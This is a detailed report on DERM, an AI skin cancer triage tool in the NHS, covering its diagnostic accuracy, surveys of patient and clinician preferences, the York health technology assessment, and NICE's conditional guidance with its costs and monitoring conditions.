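Earnshaw and colleagues proposed showing doctors only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign" because DERM's exact diagnosis was often wrong in Salford. DERM was right for only 52% of the biopsied lesions that had gone straight to an in-person visit, even when they counted a melanoma label as right for a mole, which grows from the same type of cell.

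Part of their argument is that an exact label hides how uncertain the software is. They give the example of a mole with a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of being melanoma. Calling it melanoma is a reasonable precaution in triage, but a dermatologist who sees only the label can't tell this mole from one that is almost certainly a melanoma. (The words "possible" and "probable" in DERM's results give only a rough indication.)

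Broader labels would be wrong less often, but still wrong for many lesions. Of the 353 biopsied lesions in the accuracy analysis, DERM labelled 303 as some form of cancer, and "malignant" would have been right for 141 of those (47%). The label would also combine melanoma with BCC, which can usually wait longer, so staff would lose information that helps them decide whom to see first.

The proposal would not correct Salford's most worrying errors. The four cancers that DERM had cleared would still be labelled "benign", and the melanoma it had called actinic keratosis would be labelled "premalignant". Second readers would notice no difference, because they already see only lesions labelled benign.

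Earnshaw and colleagues did not measure whether DERM's labels misled anyone. They raised automation bias as a risk, but the colonoscopy study they cited was about doctors losing skills after working with AI. A direct test would randomly assign dermatologists to see the exact diagnosis, the broad category or no label, and compare how many cancers each group found. Until such a test is done, a hospital could use the exact label to set the order of appointments but show it to the examining dermatologist only after they have recorded their own diagnosis.

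### What the public and GPs want

The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a UK study of preferences led by the GP Owain Jones and published in the *British Journal of Cancer* in September. More than 2,300 GPs, patients and members of the public took part in a discrete choice experiment, in which they chose between imaginary products that differed in several features, so they had to give up one feature they liked to get another they liked more.

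The AI tools differed in accuracy, cost and where people would use them. They also differed in whether clinical guidelines recommended them and in the range of skin tones that developers had used to build and test them. Researchers usually analyse such choices by giving each feature a weight and adding the weights to get a score *V* for each tool. In a common model, the probability that someone chooses tool A over tool B is:

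P(A) = e^*V*(A) ÷ [e^*V*(A) + e^*V*(B)]

The weights that best fit people's choices show how much of one feature they would give up for another. Suppose, using invented weights, that each additional missed cancer per 100 lowers a tool's score by 0.2 and having a clinician use the tool raises it by 0.6. People would then accept up to three more missed cancers per 100 to have a clinician involved. If two tools missed the same number of cancers and a clinician used only one of them, about 65% of people would choose that one.

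In the study, GPs, patients and the public all cared most about avoiding missed cancers, and GPs gave this even more weight than the other two groups did. Participants also strongly supported testing the AI on a wide range of skin tones. They preferred a tool that a health professional uses in a GP surgery to one that patients use alone at home.

Jones had described the experiment in his 2025 Cambridge thesis, *The application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to the triage of suspicious skin*. He called the preference for use in GP surgeries "somewhat surprising" and suggested that people wanted to keep a human involved. They also valued a low rate of false alarms. The thesis reports similar preferences across the groups, so GPs may differ from everyone else only in degree.

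The experiment was about tools for primary care, so it does not show whether patients whom a GP has already referred would object if DERM discharged them without a dermatologist's review.

Results also depend on which features of screening the researchers include. Jagemann, Wensing and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Screening*, asked people to choose between screening by a doctor in person, a doctor working remotely and two kinds of AI. They varied the price from nothing to €40 and the wait from none to four weeks, but not the accuracy. Someone who chose the doctor may have assumed that the doctor would miss fewer cancers.

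People may also choose differently when the lesion is their own. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a choice study among Australian women, reports this "hypothetical bias" as a limitation and notes that the information participants received about AI may have changed their preferences.

### Trust when a dermatologist checks the AI

Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, tested how people respond to a skin cancer app's result when a dermatologist has also checked it. They studied 879 members of a Dutch hospital's patient panel, whose average age was 62.5. About a fifth had a history of skin cancer.

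The researchers randomly assigned 438 people to imagine using the app because a mole worried them, and 441 to imagine using it out of curiosity. Everyone then saw four invented results in random order: a high-risk and a low-risk result from AI alone, and one of each from AI with a remote dermatologist. After each result, they rated their trust from 0 to 100 and said what they would do next.

Average trust was 65.7 for AI alone and 76.9 with a dermatologist involved. The odds of a stronger intention to follow the advice were 1.7 times higher with the dermatologist, though the number of people with a stronger intention rose by less than that may suggest. The percentages below combine the worried and curious groups.

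| Result and intended response | AI alone | AI with dermatologist |
|---|---|---|
| High risk: book a GP appointment the same day | 58% | 66% |
| High risk: no plan to book within a week | 10% | 6% |
| Low risk: watch the mole or do nothing | 45% | 57% |
| Low risk: book a GP appointment within a week | 34% | 28% |

After a high-risk result from AI alone, 12% of curious users did not plan to book an appointment within a week, compared with 7% of worried users.

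The researchers had invented all the results, so the supervised ones were no more accurate than the others. People trusted the supervised results more because they believed a dermatologist was involved. That trust can prevent an unnecessary appointment if a low-risk result is correct, but the patient may be slower to seek help if it is wrong. A second read therefore needs to find enough missed cancers to justify the extra confidence it gives patients.

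Participants saw both types of advice and may have guessed what the researchers were comparing. Panel members are also likely to be more engaged with health care than most people, and none was making a decision about a real lesion. Swain and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch study in which 54% of patients with a benign lesion and a low-risk app rating said they would have felt reassured enough to cancel their GP visit. But the Dutch insurance claims showed that users often saw a doctor about benign growths even when the app had given them only low-risk results.

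### Patients and staff in DERM services

In the evaluation that NIHR ARC KSS summarised, 85% of surveyed patients rated the DERM service good or very good. 67% valued AI as a way to get an appointment faster, but 13% were uncomfortable with its use in their diagnosis.

The Health Research Authority's *Patients’ and professionals’ experiences of DERM* describes a plan to invite about 3,000 patients to a survey and interview up to 40 patients and 40 staff. NICE reports that the researchers interviewed 21 patients and 18 staff. The patients particularly liked how quickly they were assessed, but some accepted the AI only if a professional also reviewed the result. This second read reassured both patients and staff, and some staff opposed removing it.

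An earlier survey by Kawsar and colleagues, *Patient perspectives of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, was also positive, with most respondents confident about computers helping doctors with diagnosis. Skin Analytics publicised the finding that 62% of the 268 patients would rather have a computer assess their skin than wait weeks to see a dermatologist, as reported in Medical Device Network's *Poll finds NHS patients would rather be assessed by AI than wait*. That question combines preferences about AI and speed, so patients might have answered differently if the alternative had been a dermatologist reviewing their photographs within a few days.

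Support for AI in general does not always extend to autonomous use. In *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, 25 of the 29 people interviewed approved of using AI for early diagnosis in primary care. But Jones's thesis, which includes interviews with the same kinds of participants, reports that people preferred to start with a human involved. Walton and colleagues found "substantial resistance" among patients and clinicians to AI without any assessment by a dermatologist. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face examination because they thought it more thorough.

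These surveys may also miss the people with the strongest objections. A survey of people attending for DERM would not capture the views of patients who had declined teledermatology, and NIHR ARC KSS recommended further study of this group.

### Whether discharged patients know when to return

A patient discharged with a missed cancer may have no way back to a doctor except by acting on the safety-netting advice. The high satisfaction scores do not measure whether patients understood this advice.

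The lay members of NICE's committee worried that patients cleared by AI alone would not trust the result and would return to their GP. These visits would create extra work, but it would be more dangerous for a patient to trust a wrong result.

The number of patients who return is hard to interpret. In the NIHR ARC KSS evaluation, no patient discharged by the second readers returned within six months and was found to have been wrongly discharged. The second readers may have missed no cancers, or patients with a missed cancer may have failed to notice a change or to act on it in time.

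Swain and colleagues' experiment does not settle the matter either, because they counted two answers to a low-risk result as equally good adherence: watching the mole and booking an appointment if it changed, and seeking no further medical assessment. Both avoid an unnecessary visit, but only the first follows safety-netting advice.

Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026) reports a randomised study of 2,345 people in the United States who had recently looked for information about a skin problem. Those who used an AI app were better at naming the condition than those who used an ordinary web search, but only modestly better at choosing the next step.

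Patients also need accurate figures to give informed consent and to judge how closely to watch a lesion after discharge. Skin Analytics' *Patient Information* says that DERM correctly identifies skin cancer in 97 out of 100 patients, without making clear that this means 100 patients who have skin cancer. It also says that DERM is right 99.8% of the time when it rules out melanoma, and gives this as 999 in every 1,000 patients. The correct number is 998, which means two missed melanomas for every 1,000 patients in whom DERM rules it out, instead of one.

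A hospital could test its discharge letter by phoning a sample of patients a month later. Staff could ask patients which lesion the result covered, whether it ruled out cancer completely and what change would make them see a doctor. They could call again after a year to ask whether patients who had noticed such a change had seen a doctor.

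## How official reviewers judged the evidence and what conditions they set

An accuracy study measures how often software was right about one group of patients. To decide whether to pay for the software, a health service also needs to know whether different studies found similar results, how much their flaws may have inflated those results, what care the patients would otherwise have had, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. A health technology assessment considers these questions together. A team at the University of York carried one out for DERM, and NICE used it to decide whether the NHS should adopt the software.

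Walton and colleagues published the York report in February 2026, but they searched for studies in October and November 2023. The report therefore does not cover the Salford study, most of Skin Analytics' recent monitoring data or the waiting-time analysis of 24 trusts.

### What the York team found

Walton and colleagues screened 1,946 records and found six studies of DERM. Two tested an early version that checked only for melanoma, so the full analysis covered the other four: DERM-003, DERM-005, the Birmingham and West Suffolk record, and an unpublished before-and-after study in Leicestershire. None had medium- or long-term data on deaths or cancers that spread.

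The team had planned to pool sensitivity and specificity in a single analysis because the two are linked. Only three studies reported both, which was too few for this method, so the team averaged each measure separately. The published report leaves out the averages because they are confidential.

The report's headline figures are a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 65.4%. Walton and colleagues calculated them from unpublished data rather than by pooling the four studies. Skin Analytics supplied the data, which covered lesions assessed in Birmingham and at Chelsea and Westminster between April 2022 and September 2023. Some of these patients were probably also in the published studies, so the similar results are not independent confirmation.

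The team also rated each accuracy study for risk of bias, using a standard checklist:

| | Choice of patients | How researchers ran the software | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 | High | Low | Unclear |
| DERM-005 | High | Low at the planned thresholds, high at the live-service ones | Low |
| Birmingham and West Suffolk | High | Low for version A, high for version B | Low |

All three studies scored badly on patient selection because they excluded many people whom a clinic would normally see. Version B scored worse than version A because Skin Analytics changed the algorithm during the study to improve specificity. The results from Birmingham and West Suffolk were better but are therefore less reliable.

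The "low" ratings for the reference standard look generous. Walton and colleagues themselves note that patients discharged by a dermatologist had no further tests, so some cancers may have been missed.

#### The estimate that half of patients could avoid a dermatologist

Walton and colleagues used the company's data to estimate what would happen if hospitals acted on DERM's label alone. They assumed that melanoma, SCC and rarer cancers need an urgent referral, that BCC and Bowen's disease need a routine one, and that everything else can be discharged or treated locally. For 10,000 lesions, their percentages give:

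| | Lesions |
|---|---|
| Discharged or treated locally | 5,230 |
| Referred urgently | 3,900 |
| Referred routinely | 870 |
| Referred, but did not need it | 3,060 |

About 20 of the wrongly discharged lesions would be melanomas or SCCs. Another 740 lesions, mostly BCCs, would get an urgent referral when a routine one would be enough, because DERM often labels a BCC as something more serious.

The 52% estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Live services have discharged far fewer than half of their patients, for two likely reasons. First, the estimate covers only lesions that DERM can assess. If a quarter of all referred lesions are ineligible, 52% of the eligible ones is 39% of the total. Second, the estimate treats actinic keratoses and atypical naevi as needing no referral, but NHS hospitals normally have a dermatologist review any lesion with those labels.

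#### An uncertain effect on care

Walton and colleagues concluded that DERM's accuracy was promising in selected patients but its effect on care was uncertain. They warned that it might slow diagnosis, which could happen if it added a step for patients who needed a dermatologist anyway. Nobody had measured the accuracy of the whole pathway, including the dermatologist's later decisions, with or without DERM.

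Their finding of "substantial resistance" among clinicians rests partly on a survey in Leicestershire, where 17% of consultants were confident that AI could reliably tell benign lesions from malignant ones. This appears to be the staff survey with six respondents mentioned in NICE's draft guidance, in which case the 17% was one person.

### From "more research" to conditional use

NICE assessed DERM through its early value assessment programme, which is for promising technologies that still lack evidence. In this programme, NICE judges whether the NHS can use a product safely while researchers collect more data, which is a lower standard than approval for routine use.

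In a draft decision in August 2024, NICE's committee ruled out core NHS funding for AI triage until more research was done. Its main worry was safety. DERM's sensitivity for melanoma was 95% in the company's data, so the committee pointed out that autonomous use could wrongly discharge 1 in 20 people with melanoma. A second read would reduce that risk but might use up the staff time that DERM was supposed to save.

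The final guidance of 1 May 2025 reversed the recommendation:

| | Draft, August 2024 | Final, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in the NHS | Only after more research | Allowed for three years while evidence is collected |
| Core NHS funding | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity compared with dermatologists | Unclear whether DERM is as sensitive as teledermatology | No evidence that DERM is less sensitive |
| Moleanalyzer Pro | More research needed | Outside the assessment |

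NICE changed its recommendation after a resolution panel reviewed the decision. These panels hear complaints that NICE has broken its own procedures. The panel decided that the committee had not followed the framework for early value assessments. The committee had already accepted that DERM had potential benefits, that some patients and staff found it acceptable, and that hospitals could reduce the risks. The panel said that under the framework, those findings should have led to a conditional recommendation.

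The panel therefore ruled on procedure and had no new trial to consider. NICE's committee had noted that neither DERM-003 nor DERM-005 tested for equivalence, so it was "not certain" that DERM was as sensitive as dermatologists. It had then agreed that there was no evidence of DERM being less sensitive, because the confidence intervals overlapped. By the time the panel summarised the findings, this had become the stronger claim that DERM "would not miss more cancers", and the panel relied on it. Overlapping intervals do not show that, because DERM-005 included too few cancers to rule out that DERM was clearly less sensitive.

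### The arguments over the draft

NICE published the 191 numbered comments from the public consultation on the draft, along with its replies. Skin Analytics and the clinicians who criticised DERM disagreed on many points, although the company was responding to the draft and not to the clinicians.

#### Whether DERM improves on good teledermatology

The British Association of Dermatologists said there was a lack of evidence that AI added anything to an established teledermatology service. In response to a similar point in the draft, Skin Analytics said that teledermatology still takes up dermatologists' time and that there are too few dermatologists to do it. The company also considered face-to-face care the fairer comparison, because fewer than half of urgent skin referrals were going through teledermatology in early 2024/25.

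A clinician whose hospital had run teledermatology since 2017 gave figures that partly support both sides. With DERM, 37% of cases could be discharged without a clinician's review, and biopsies and routine follow-ups had fallen. But about 6% of referrals needed an urgent face-to-face appointment both before and after DERM was introduced. DERM therefore saved that hospital time on reading images and later care, but did not free up urgent clinic slots.

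#### Missed cancers

The Association wanted "substantially more evidence" before hospitals dropped the second read. Skin Analytics argued that the draft set a standard for DERM that dermatologists do not meet. It cited a 2024 meta-analysis in which teledermatology's sensitivity for skin cancer was 84.2%. That figure comes from different patients, so it cannot be compared directly with DERM's.

The clinician from the 2017 service reported that DERM had missed six cancers, three of them melanomas, among over 12,000 patients in more than two years. Over eight months, the hospital had noticed 18 missed or delayed diagnoses, 11 of them melanomas, on pathways without AI, a count the clinician called anecdotal. The two totals can't be compared without knowing how many patients took each route and how thoroughly anyone looked for missed cancers.

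A co-author of DERM-005, who declared that interest, doubted that a study large enough to prove equal sensitivity would be ethical or affordable. Getting an independent dermatologist's opinion on every lesion and following up the ones that were cleared would probably be harder than finding enough patients, since one hospital had already put 12,000 people through DERM.

#### False alarms and unnecessary referrals

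Another clinician, six months into a local trial, had seen DERM label ulcerated BCCs as melanoma. DERM's instructions exclude ulcerated lesions, but the clinician noted that a healthcare assistant may not recognise one. The clinician also found it hard to tell patients they needed no treatment after the software had classified a lesion as high risk, and suspected that biopsies had risen as a result. The 2017 service, by contrast, reported a 10% fall in biopsies. Neither account had a comparison group, and each could be accurate for its own hospital.

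The same clinician questioned whether AI was the right remedy, since many of the lesions that DERM clears should perhaps never have reached the urgent pathway, and better training and guidance for GPs might cost less. NICE assessed only what happens after a GP refers a patient, so it did not compare DERM with better GP training and guidance.

#### Black and brown skin

Skin Analytics reported that DERM had assessed 1,981 lesions on skin types V and VI and found all 27 cancers among them. Showing a sensitivity of at least 95% would take 59 cancers, more than twice as many.

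The company also argued that withholding DERM would harm patients with darker skin. By its figures, 48.9% of Black patients and 60.6% of Asian patients with skin cancer were diagnosed through the urgent pathway, compared with 67.3% of white patients. DERM could help those on the routine list if it freed appointments for them, even if it were not allowed to discharge patients with darker skin by itself.

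#### Other products

The British Association of Dermatologists did not oppose AI in principle, but it feared that approving one product for one purpose would lead people to assume that AI was proven more widely, including in GP surgeries, and would discourage research on competing products. It pointed to work on an NHS-owned collection of images that could be used to test any company's software. This would let the NHS compare products without relying on each manufacturer's own data.

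### What DERM costs and whether it is worth it

NICE lists these prices:

| Service | Price per referral |
|---|---|
| DERM assessment | £30 |
| Virtual review by NHS teledermatology staff | £8.20 extra |
| Assessment and NHS review, if the hospital shares biopsy results with the company | £35.90 in total |
| Second read by the company's dermatologist | £17 extra |

Sharing biopsy results saves a hospital £2.30 per referral. One clinician asked whether the NHS was selling this data too cheaply, since the company can use it to improve its product.

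The hospital pays the £30 fee for every patient DERM assesses but saves a dermatologist's time only on those DERM discharges. The fee works out to £120 per discharge if DERM discharges a quarter of patients, or about £58 if it discharges 52%, as in the York estimate. Spending £120 might be easier to justify if it saves a half-hour clinic appointment than if it saves ten minutes of reviewing photographs.

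Skin Analytics submitted an economic model it had developed with the Exeter Test Group. NICE concluded that autonomous DERM could be cost-effective compared with face-to-face assessment but was less sure about the comparison with teledermatology. That comparison depends heavily on specificity, the share of harmless lesions that dermatologists can clear from images, and estimates range from 35% to 84.3%. The next table applies these estimates to 10,000 lesions, of which 9,400 are not cancer.

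| | Specificity | Harmless lesions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Teledermatology, lowest estimate (DERM pilot sites) | 35% | 6,110 |
| DERM, as assumed in the company's model | 42% | 5,452 |
| Teledermatology in DERM-005 | 71.9% | 2,641 |
| Teledermatology, highest estimate (Cochrane review) | 84.3% | 1,476 |

DERM would flag between about 660 fewer and almost 4,000 more harmless lesions than dermatologists. In practice, a dermatologist then reviews the images DERM flags and can discharge more patients, so a hospital would not have to see all 5,452 in clinic. But the range still affects the hospital's value for money, because preventing clinic visits and biopsies saves much more than cutting reading time.

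Neither extreme is safe to assume. One consultation respondent, apparently the company, calculated that a specificity of 84.3% would mean discharging 79% of urgent referrals, far more than any NHS teledermatology service it knew of. DERM's own 42% is also well below the 65% to 73% found in several studies.

Walton and colleagues also objected that the company's model assumed adding any triage step would improve sensitivity, and that some of its biopsy and treatment costs differed from those NICE normally uses. They found no published study of DERM's cost-effectiveness. Skin Analytics countered that several reports, including one it had commissioned and helped to produce, had found about £2 of benefit for every £1 spent.

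NHS England argued that DERM is worth buying if the time it frees goes to patients who would otherwise wait, even if it is no cheaper than a dermatologist. Its reason was that hospitals could not recruit enough dermatologists at any realistic price. Neither the company's model nor the York team's proposed alternative included the value of the freed time, and NICE asked for future models to include it.

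### The conditions in the order a hospital meets them

NICE set the formal conditions, and NHS England proposed much of the practical detail during the consultation.

#### Regulatory approval

Before using DERM, a hospital has to check that DERM has a valid medical device certificate and has passed NHS England's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which include clinical safety, data protection and cybersecurity.

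DERM has a European CE mark in Class III, which under EU law includes diagnostic software if a decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines its technical and clinical evidence before the product can go on sale. When NICE wrote its draft, DERM had only the British UKCA mark in the lower Class IIa, so the newer certificate reflects closer scrutiny.

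Class III describes how much harm an error could do, not how accurate the software is. The certificate means the manufacturer has shown acceptable safety and performance for the stated use. It does not show that DERM misses fewer cancers than dermatologists, shortens waits or is worth its price. The notified body also does not test DERM with each hospital's staff and patients.

The UK regulator decides whether a company may sell a device, while NICE decides whether the NHS should use it in place of its existing care. One consultation response nevertheless argued that if NICE doubted the safety of autonomous DERM, it should also question the regulator's decision to allow it on the market.

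#### Informed consent

Patients must agree before AI analyses their images. NHS England said that those who refuse can join a face-to-face or teledermatology list instead. At one hospital using DERM autonomously, 99.95% of patients had consented. This may reflect confidence in the software, but patients may also have felt they had no real choice or wanted to avoid a longer wait. A clinician elsewhere reported that many patients arrived without understanding the pathway, despite good leaflets, and needed extra time. NICE wants patients to know how AI compares with a dermatologist in accuracy and waiting time, although the evidence for both comparisons is weak.

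#### A second read at first

NHS England wanted a human to review DERM's discharges when a hospital first started using it. NICE is less strict, and lists a professional's review among the protocols that hospitals should use "when necessary". Neither set a number of lesions or an acceptable rate of missed cancers at which a hospital could stop these reviews. NHS England said only that they should continue until "the main stakeholders" agreed that autonomous use was safe. One trust in East Anglia stopped its reviews in September 2024, after almost 9,000 cases and four known missed cancers.

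The York team estimated that if DERM's sensitivity is 95%, a second read could raise it to around 98%. This estimate is missing from the public version of their report but appears in NICE's guidance.

#### A continued second read for black or brown skin

For these patients, NICE requires a professional's review while the evidence is being collected. NHS England calls its arrangement a "dual pathway", in which DERM assesses the images and the hospital's dermatologists also review them. This produces data on darker skin without relying on DERM to discharge anyone.

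Staff have to decide who qualifies, and they usually use the Fitzpatrick scale to do so. Clinical experts told NICE that spectrophotometry, which measures the light that skin reflects, would be more accurate. NHS England replied that few clinics have the equipment.

#### Monitoring

Hospitals must check DERM's accuracy regularly. NHS England said that the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, already requires Skin Analytics to send performance data to the hospitals that use DERM. It also planned to compare results before and after each software update, since a new version could be worse for some lesions. Researchers at the University of Birmingham said that economic models should include the cost of repeated local checks.

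NICE does not say how far accuracy must fall before a hospital should stop using the software. Each hospital would have to set its own limit, ideally before it sees any results.

#### Evidence for the 2028 review

NICE allows the use of DERM only if the company and hospitals are collecting the evidence set out in its evidence generation plan. The main gaps are:

- how accurate teledermatology is with DERM and without it, especially on black or brown skin
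- how many lesions each approach identifies as benign, and how many of those patients then join a non-urgent dermatology list
- how many patients still need a face-to-face appointment
- what share of referred lesions each approach can assess

Skin Analytics must confirm every year that this work is on track, and NICE can change or withdraw the guidance if it is not. The company must submit its results after three years, around May 2028. NICE will then decide whether the NHS can adopt DERM routinely.

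The British Association of Dermatologists complained that nobody had defined "sufficient" evidence. NICE replied that the plan would explain how studies of live services could fill the gaps. These studies need comparison hospitals that use teledermatology without AI, which will become harder to find as DERM spreads. NHS England had already warned that uneven use of both technologies made comparisons very difficult.

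NICE also advised hospitals agreeing the length of a contract to remember that its recommendation might change. The South East's three-year programme started in autumn 2026, so it is due to run for more than a year after the evidence period ends.
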